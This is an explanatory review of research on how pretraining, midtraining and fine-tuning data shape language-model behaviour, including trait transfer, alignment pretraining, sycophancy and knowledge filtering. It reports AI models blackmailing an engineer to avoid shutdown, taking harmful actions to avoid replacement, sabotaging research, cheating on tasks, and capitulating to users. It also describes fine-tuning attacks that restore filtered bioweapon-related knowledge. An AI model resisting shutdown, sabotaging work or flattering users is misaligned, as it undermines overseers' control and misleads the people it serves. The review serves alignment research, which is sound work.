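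Deleting individual tokens can remove more of the effect than deleting whole answers, but not all of it. Tang and Yen's two teachers would have chosen different next tokens in about 2% of the text. Leaving these tokens out of the loss reduced the difference between the two Granite students from 23.5 to 9.5 points, while leaving out the same number of random tokens didn't reduce it. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), five tokens per answer accounted for about 70% of a measure of how far the text favoured the teacher's trait. But in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), the trait still grew stronger as the dataset grew from 10,000 to 60,000 examples, even with the first token where the teacher differed from the student masked in each example.

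Finding such tokens also requires a comparison model without the trait, which a developer may not have if nobody suspects the trait. Many of these tokens are common words, such as "how" and "rather", that no reader would flag. In Tang and Yen's experiment, having another model rewrite the answers didn't remove the difference between teachers, and the rewriting sometimes added new habits.

### Inspecting examples and datasets

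Reading examples one at a time can still reveal false answers, dangerous advice and faulty code, which are worth removing. But someone who reads one example where a user's correct answer is confirmed can't tell that users are never wrong anywhere in the dataset. Murray and colleagues therefore built a tool that searches for features shared by many examples, and applied it to Tülu 3, a model with public training data. They traced many of the model's odd responses to simple causes, such as an unnoticed correlation within one set of examples or an unintended association between two sets.

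Once developers have found such a pattern, they can add examples in which the competing rules give different answers, such as problems where the user is wrong. The new examples have to otherwise resemble the existing ones. If every correction came from a source with its own template, the model could learn to correct users only when it saw that template, much as Clarke and colleagues' student learned to use German only for Michael. Clarke and colleagues suggest that developers remove or standardize templates and tags that identify a source before they mix the data, but they haven't tested this.

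Testing a model trained on only one part of the data can miss effects that depend on the rest, just as reading that part alone can. In Clarke and colleagues' reward-hacking experiment, a test after training on only the inoculated examples would have found almost no extra misalignment, because the larger effect appeared only when the clean examples were included too. A useful test has to use the model trained on the full mixture and include both ordinary questions and prompts that resemble each part of the training data.

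## What pretraining still decides after fine-tuning

A base model has tendencies before any fine-tuning, and tests of the finished model can't show which of them survived. The cleanest way to find out is to pretrain several models on different data, give them all the same post-training and compare the results. Any consistent difference must come from pretraining. Few researchers can afford this experiment, since even a model with 7 billion weights costs about $35,000 to train from scratch.

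### Text about AI in the pretraining data

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Alignment Pretraining* to test whether pretraining text about AI affects how a model behaves. Web text contains many stories about rogue machines and articles about how AI might deceive people. A model that learns from this text to expect bad behaviour from AIs may behave badly when its prompt identifies it as an AI. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

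The team pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens, then midtrained them on 50 billion more. One model trained on ordinary data. For another, a keyword filter removed most documents about AI, which made up about 9% of the pretraining text. Other models trained on the ordinary data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well or badly. The synthetic documents included news articles, research papers and film summaries.

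The main test had 2,671 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered similar scenarios. All the models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations for SFT and about 270,000 pairs of answers for DPO. The table shows the share of questions on which each model chose the bad action. For the last column, the models were given a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) to be helpful, honest and harmless.

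| Text about AI | Before post-training | After, no system prompt | After, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Mostly removed | 30.9% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Good behaviour added throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Good behaviour added in midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Bad behaviour added throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Bad behaviour added in midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% | 42.3% |

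Documents about good behaviour lowered the base model's rate from 45% to 9%. The rate also fell from 40% to 6% on 1,503 questions from a textbook that the synthetic documents had not covered, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular scenarios.

Post-training reduced the effect but left roughly 60% to 80% of it. The model with good behaviour added throughout was 36 points better than the ordinary model before post-training and 22 points better afterwards. With the system prompt "You are an AI assistant", which is closer to the wording used for the base models, the difference afterwards was 29 points.

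The documents about bad behaviour also seem to have had an effect that survived post-training, though not always the one the designers expected. A model trained on them throughout pretraining ended up better than the ordinary model after post-training, while one trained on them only in midtraining ended up worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target, but they have no firm explanation.

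The test may overstate the underlying change. The ordinary model most strongly favoured answers because of their position in the list. The team averaged over both orders, which pulls such a model's score towards the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its 45% may reflect an inability to choose by content. The team also trained only one model per condition.

The post-training was also weak for this comparison, because its safety examples mostly concerned misuse and toxic text, while the test covered deception and seeking power. Without a system prompt, the released 7-billion-weight versions of OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 scored 17% and 15%, close to the best model's 13% in the same condition. These models differ in many other ways, but their scores are some evidence that adding documents about well-behaved AI isn't the only way to get a low rate. Adding the documents throughout pretraining also lowered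 the average score on seven general tests from 49% to 45%.

### Whether further training brings old tendencies back

If post-training only covers up a base model's tendencies, later training on something unrelated might uncover them. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues cite earlier work that reported this effect, called alignment elasticity. An early draft of the paper seemed to confirm it. After about 120 million tokens of harmless multiple-choice questions and Python, both the ordinary model and the one trained on text about badly behaved AI moved back towards how they had behaved before post-training.

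The revised paper withdraws that result. The team repeated the test with 728 million tokens in 1.86 million conversations, and every model kept roughly the rate it had at the end of post-training. The larger test is better evidence, so there is currently little reason to think that harmless fine-tuning restores this tendency. Harmless fine-tuning can still change other behaviours, for example by weakening refusals. In other experiments, researchers trained a model to show a behaviour only after a certain cue, and the behaviour persisted through later safety training.

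The good documents didn't protect the models from harmful fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned four of their models on bad medical, financial and sports advice. All four became broadly misaligned, and no version of the pretraining data consistently gave a lower rate of misalignment. Pretraining had changed how the models behaved by default, but not how easily narrow training could change that behavior.

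*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) did find that pretraining influenced emergent misalignment in an artificial dataset. On the hardest task, a larger share of misaligned responses in the pretraining data raised the rate of misalignment in other domains after narrow harmful fine-tuning from about 7% to 15%. On the easiest task, the rate stayed between 15% and 18%. The two results may differ because Tice and colleagues added documents amounting to only 1% of the data, while the artificial experiment varied the relevant share from about a third to all of it.

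### Larger models and longer post-training

Tice and colleagues used no reinforcement learning (RL), which now makes up much of commercial post-training. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test that included it. The team took a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, and trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the documents about good behaviour and another on the same amount about bad behaviour. A third copy skipped this stage. The team then put all three through SFT and RL on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks, but left out safety training because it might have hidden the effect.

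On the multiple-choice questions from the original study, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. The order did not hold on tests that looked less like the documents. On five of the seven chat-based tests, the models trained on good and on bad behaviour did about equally well. The model trained on good behaviour did better on a blackmail scenario, and the one trained on bad behaviour did better on a test of concern for people's long-term interests. Both did at least as well as the model trained on neither set of documents. In tests where the model acted as an agent, the three models' average scores were statistically indistinguishable.

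OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment may make the subject more salient to a model, whether the AI in them behaves well or badly. That would explain why both sets of documents helped on chat. The experiment used only one kind of document, only at the midtraining stage, and 340 million tokens may have been too few. Still, it is good evidence that models can differ greatly on multiple-choice questions about imaginary dilemmas without clearly differing in what they do as agents.

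Anthropic reached a more favourable conclusion with different documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the models' safety training had consisted of chats without tools, but in the scenario they acted as agents. The team concluded that because safety training had not covered this kind of situation, the models fell back on what pretraining had taught them to expect from an AI in a dramatic story. One piece of evidence was that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research much more often in a test when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

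The team then trained a base model on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out its intended character, and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. The stories weren't about blackmail. With a large, carefully made set of these documents and stories, the blackmail rate after chat training fell from 65% to 19%, and the improvement from such documents persisted through RL.

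This conflicts with OpenAI's result on agents, and no published work has established why. The most obvious difference is that Anthropic's documents described a character and the reasons behind its choices, while the ones OpenAI used mostly described single decisions. But Tice and colleagues also tried stories, including classic novels rewritten to include a steadfast AI companion, and these worked much worse than documents about specific dilemmas. Their models were far smaller and their test closely matched the dilemmas, so either of these could explain that result.

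Kutasov and colleagues' other experiments show that fine-tuning can override the tendency they attribute to pretraining. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 3 million tokens of chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. This reduced misbehaviour in their agent scenarios from 22% to nearly zero. A much larger set of examples in which the assistant avoided misbehaving in similar scenarios reduced it only to 15%.

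### How earlier documents change what fine-tuning teaches

Pretraining can also determine which of several lessons a model takes from the same examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a Llama base model with 8 billion weights on documents that explained a preference for certain cheeses. In the first copy's documents, the reason was that the cheeses were affordable, and in the second's, that they were American. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats, in which the assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. The first copy came to favour cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

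The fine-tuning chats fitted both values equally well, so the earlier documents determined which one the model learned. The documents and chats worked better together than either did alone. A model trained to confirm right answers also agrees with wrong ones because its training examples fit more than one behavior, but here the developers resolved that ambiguity before fine-tuning began.

The method also worked on a more serious problem. In tests where an agent learns that it may be replaced and can cause harm to prevent it, midtraining on a document about self-preservation, followed by fine-tuning on simple conversations, gave these results:

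| Model | Rate of harmful actions before | Fine-tuning with written reasoning only | Midtraining and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The advantage shrinks as fine-tuning grows. When Li and colleagues increased the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000, Qwen3-32B scored close to zero with or without the midtraining, provided that the examples included written reasoning. The test can't distinguish between models that both score near zero, so midtraining may still have an effect that it can't detect. But the result suggests that what a model read earlier matters most when later training is limited.

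The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios about advanced AI, made a similar argument before any of these experiments. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, it defends itself against the charge that writing about dangerous AI helps bring it about. The group argues that pretraining is a minority influence on a model's values. It notes that Claude 4 behaved mostly like the assistant its developers had trained, not like a robot from a film, and seemed to share its developers' interest in animal welfare, which most web text doesn't. The group also cites an Anthropic experiment in which documents claiming that Claude often cheats on tasks made it cheat more, until ordinary post-training removed most of the effect.

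The group expected post-training to matter more as its share of computation grew from between 1 and 10% to about half by 2026, but it concedes that no formal argument links a stage's share of computation to its influence on a model's values. OpenAI's experiment supports the group's general view, because RL influenced the chat results more than the documents did. The blackmail case is harder to reconcile with that view if Kutasov and colleagues are right that Claude 4 was falling back on its pretraining. Even if pretraining has less influence overall, it can still determine what a model does in situations that its later training missed.

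### Tracing a trait to a training stage

Most developers can't repeat pretraining to find the source of a trait, but they can test copies of a model saved during training. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind applied only Gemini's usual supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the resulting models with the released ones, which had also been through reinforcement learning.

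The results were very similar across tests of ethical dilemmas, unsafe answers, needless refusals, cheating on a programming task and behaviour on 50,000 real user prompts. Later stages such as RL therefore seem to add little to most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour. The team had not expected this, and they limit the claim to current versions of Gemini.

The experiment doesn't separate the effects of pretraining from those of SFT, because both copies had been through both stages. The same team's work on replacing SFT answers suggests that SFT matters a lot for at least two traits, since using other developers' answers to the same prompts removed both the blackmail and the doubts about the date. RL could also influence the SFT-only copies if models that had been through RL wrote some of the SFT answers, as is common, because those answers could pass on habits that RL had taught.

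A finer method is to follow one behaviour through every stage. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, did this for sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user who offers no new evidence. They tested 741 saved copies from 30 series of open models, each running from pretraining to release. Every test began with a short account of something a person did, such as baking peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, either "wrong" or "acceptable", so that every copy had the same answer to defend. The user then disagreed or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. Their main measure was

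capitulation = P(verdict changes | user disagrees) − P(verdict changes | neutral remark)

The subtraction matters because a base model often changes its verdict for no reason. In the peanut case, disagreement raised the chance of a change from 0.12 to 0.94 in Hermes-3, a capitulation of 0.82. In Meta's assistant, which is built on the same Llama base model, the chance rose only from 0.49 to 0.60.

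In averages over 240 cases, most of the models already tended to capitulate before post-training, although people often blame sycophancy on training that rewards agreement. The tendency appeared at different stages. K2-Horizon already had it at the first pretraining checkpoint tested. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, capitulation jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of midtraining, just as instruction data entered the mixture. In Apertus, it stayed low until supervised fine-tuning raised it from 0.10 to 0.27. Between base model and release, capitulation typically changed by 0.11, sometimes up and sometimes down.

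Which cases made a model give in was a different matter. For each earlier copy, Huang and Cai asked how much its responses to pressure helped to predict the released model's pattern:

I = 1 − (error using responses with and without pressure) / (error using responses without pressure)

A value of 0 means the earlier copy's responses to pressure add nothing to the prediction, and 1 means they make it perfect. For base models, the median was 0.03. For the SFT copies of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, it ranged from 0.39 to 0.89, and after preference training most series reached 0.78 to 0.97. For the 8-billion-weight Tülu 3, the copy after preference training scored 0.85, while a different assistant built from the same base model scored 0.19.

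So two assistants with the same base and similar average sycophancy can fail on different questions, which affects how developers should test them. When researchers used an earlier copy of the 70-billion-weight Tülu 3 to pick the 20% of cases where the released model would give in most, 90% of the picks were right. Another model with the same base got 50% right, and random picks would get 20%.

The pattern wasn't always new, though. In five Olmo models trained with RL directly from the base model, the base model's responses were much more informative, with values from 0.33 to 0.94. SFT and preference training seem to rewrite the pattern, while RL on its own can leave much of it in place. The data, objective and length of training all change between stages, so the study can identify the stage at which a change occurred but can't identify which of these caused it. It also measured only one-word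 verdicts on short English cases.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Pretraining's influence on knowledge is easier to demonstrate, because a model can't recall information it wasn't trained on. Developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing the relevant documents before pretraining, or they can train on everything and suppress the knowledge later. The choice matters most for models with public weights, since anyone can fine-tune them to bring suppressed knowledge back.

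O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, compared the two approaches on knowledge related to biological weapons, using a public set of questions as a safer stand-in. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. The stronger of their two filters removed every document with at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining text. A more selective version, used in midtraining, passed those documents to a small classifier and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the training computation.

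The suppression method was circuit breaking, which trains LoRA adapters to push the model's internal states for dangerous text away from their original directions while keeping its states for other text the same. Before any attack, filtering and circuit breaking worked about equally well. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, while filtering did better when the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others, reducing accuracy to chance. Neither method noticeably harmed the model's other abilities.

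Models pretrained on data with a subject filtered out resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the removed kind of text, more than ten times as much as defences added after pretraining could withstand. One of those defences, circuit breaking, changed how the model used its knowledge without removing it, and even harmless training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid it. The same training taught the filtered models nothing about the subject, because they had no knowledge of it to recover.

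O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this protection has limits. Someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can usually run many thousands, so the main obstacle is probably finding good data, which the researchers estimate could cost tens of thousands of dollars to collect. A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering resisted more kinds of attack than either method alone, but no combination withstood an attack that fine-tuned the model and then supplied the information in its prompt. The models were also small by current standards, and the tests measured factual recall rather than the ability to carry out a dangerous project.

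In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to strengthen filtering by suppressing knowledge during pretraining. They used medicine as a harmless substitute and removed the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one reversed gradient step on some of the removed documents to make those documents less likely. They measured how much medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. For comparison, they included RMU, a suppression method applied after pretraining, and a filter that hides individual medical words. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposed this filter because whole-document filters also discard useful text.

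| Method | Medical tokens needed, 0.1 billion weights | Medical tokens needed, 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Removing documents | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Removing documents, then RMU | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Hiding individual words | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Removing documents, with suppression during pretraining | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

Suppression during pretraining multiplied the amount of text an attacker needs by 3 for the smaller model and by 20 for the larger one, with almost no effect on general text. The effect on biology was somewhat larger, as expected given its overlap with medicine. The attacker still needs little text, since 2 million tokens is about 0.01% of the larger model's pretraining data.

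Glarou and Jaggi found that 100,000 tokens were enough to undo filtering, while 300 million were not enough in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, because the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical text, which depends largely on vocabulary and style that a model learns quickly. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether it could answer specialist questions, which requires many separate facts. Glarou and Jaggi's figures are therefore useful for comparing methods but probably understate how much training a filtered model needs to recover the missing knowledge.

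Developers who keep their weights private have more options. Because a filtered model can still use information supplied to it, a company could give approved users access to a database on the subject and withhold it from everyone else. Anthropic has described another approach, which confines a model's dual-use knowledge to separate internal modules that the developer can switch on or off.

Filtering works much less well on tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues point to earlier studies in which models pretrained without toxic text, and then trained to be safe, were sometimes easier to manipulate than models pretrained with it. They suspect that this is because facts and tendencies are learned differently. A technical fact comes from a small number of documents, and a model can't work it out without them. Being rude or agreeing to a harmful request requires no particular fact, and a model may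 need examples of bad behaviour in its training data to recognize and avoid it. Tice and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Removing most text about AI left a model only 4 points better than the ordinary one after post-training without a system prompt, while adding examples of an AI considering and rejecting a bad action left a model 22 points better.
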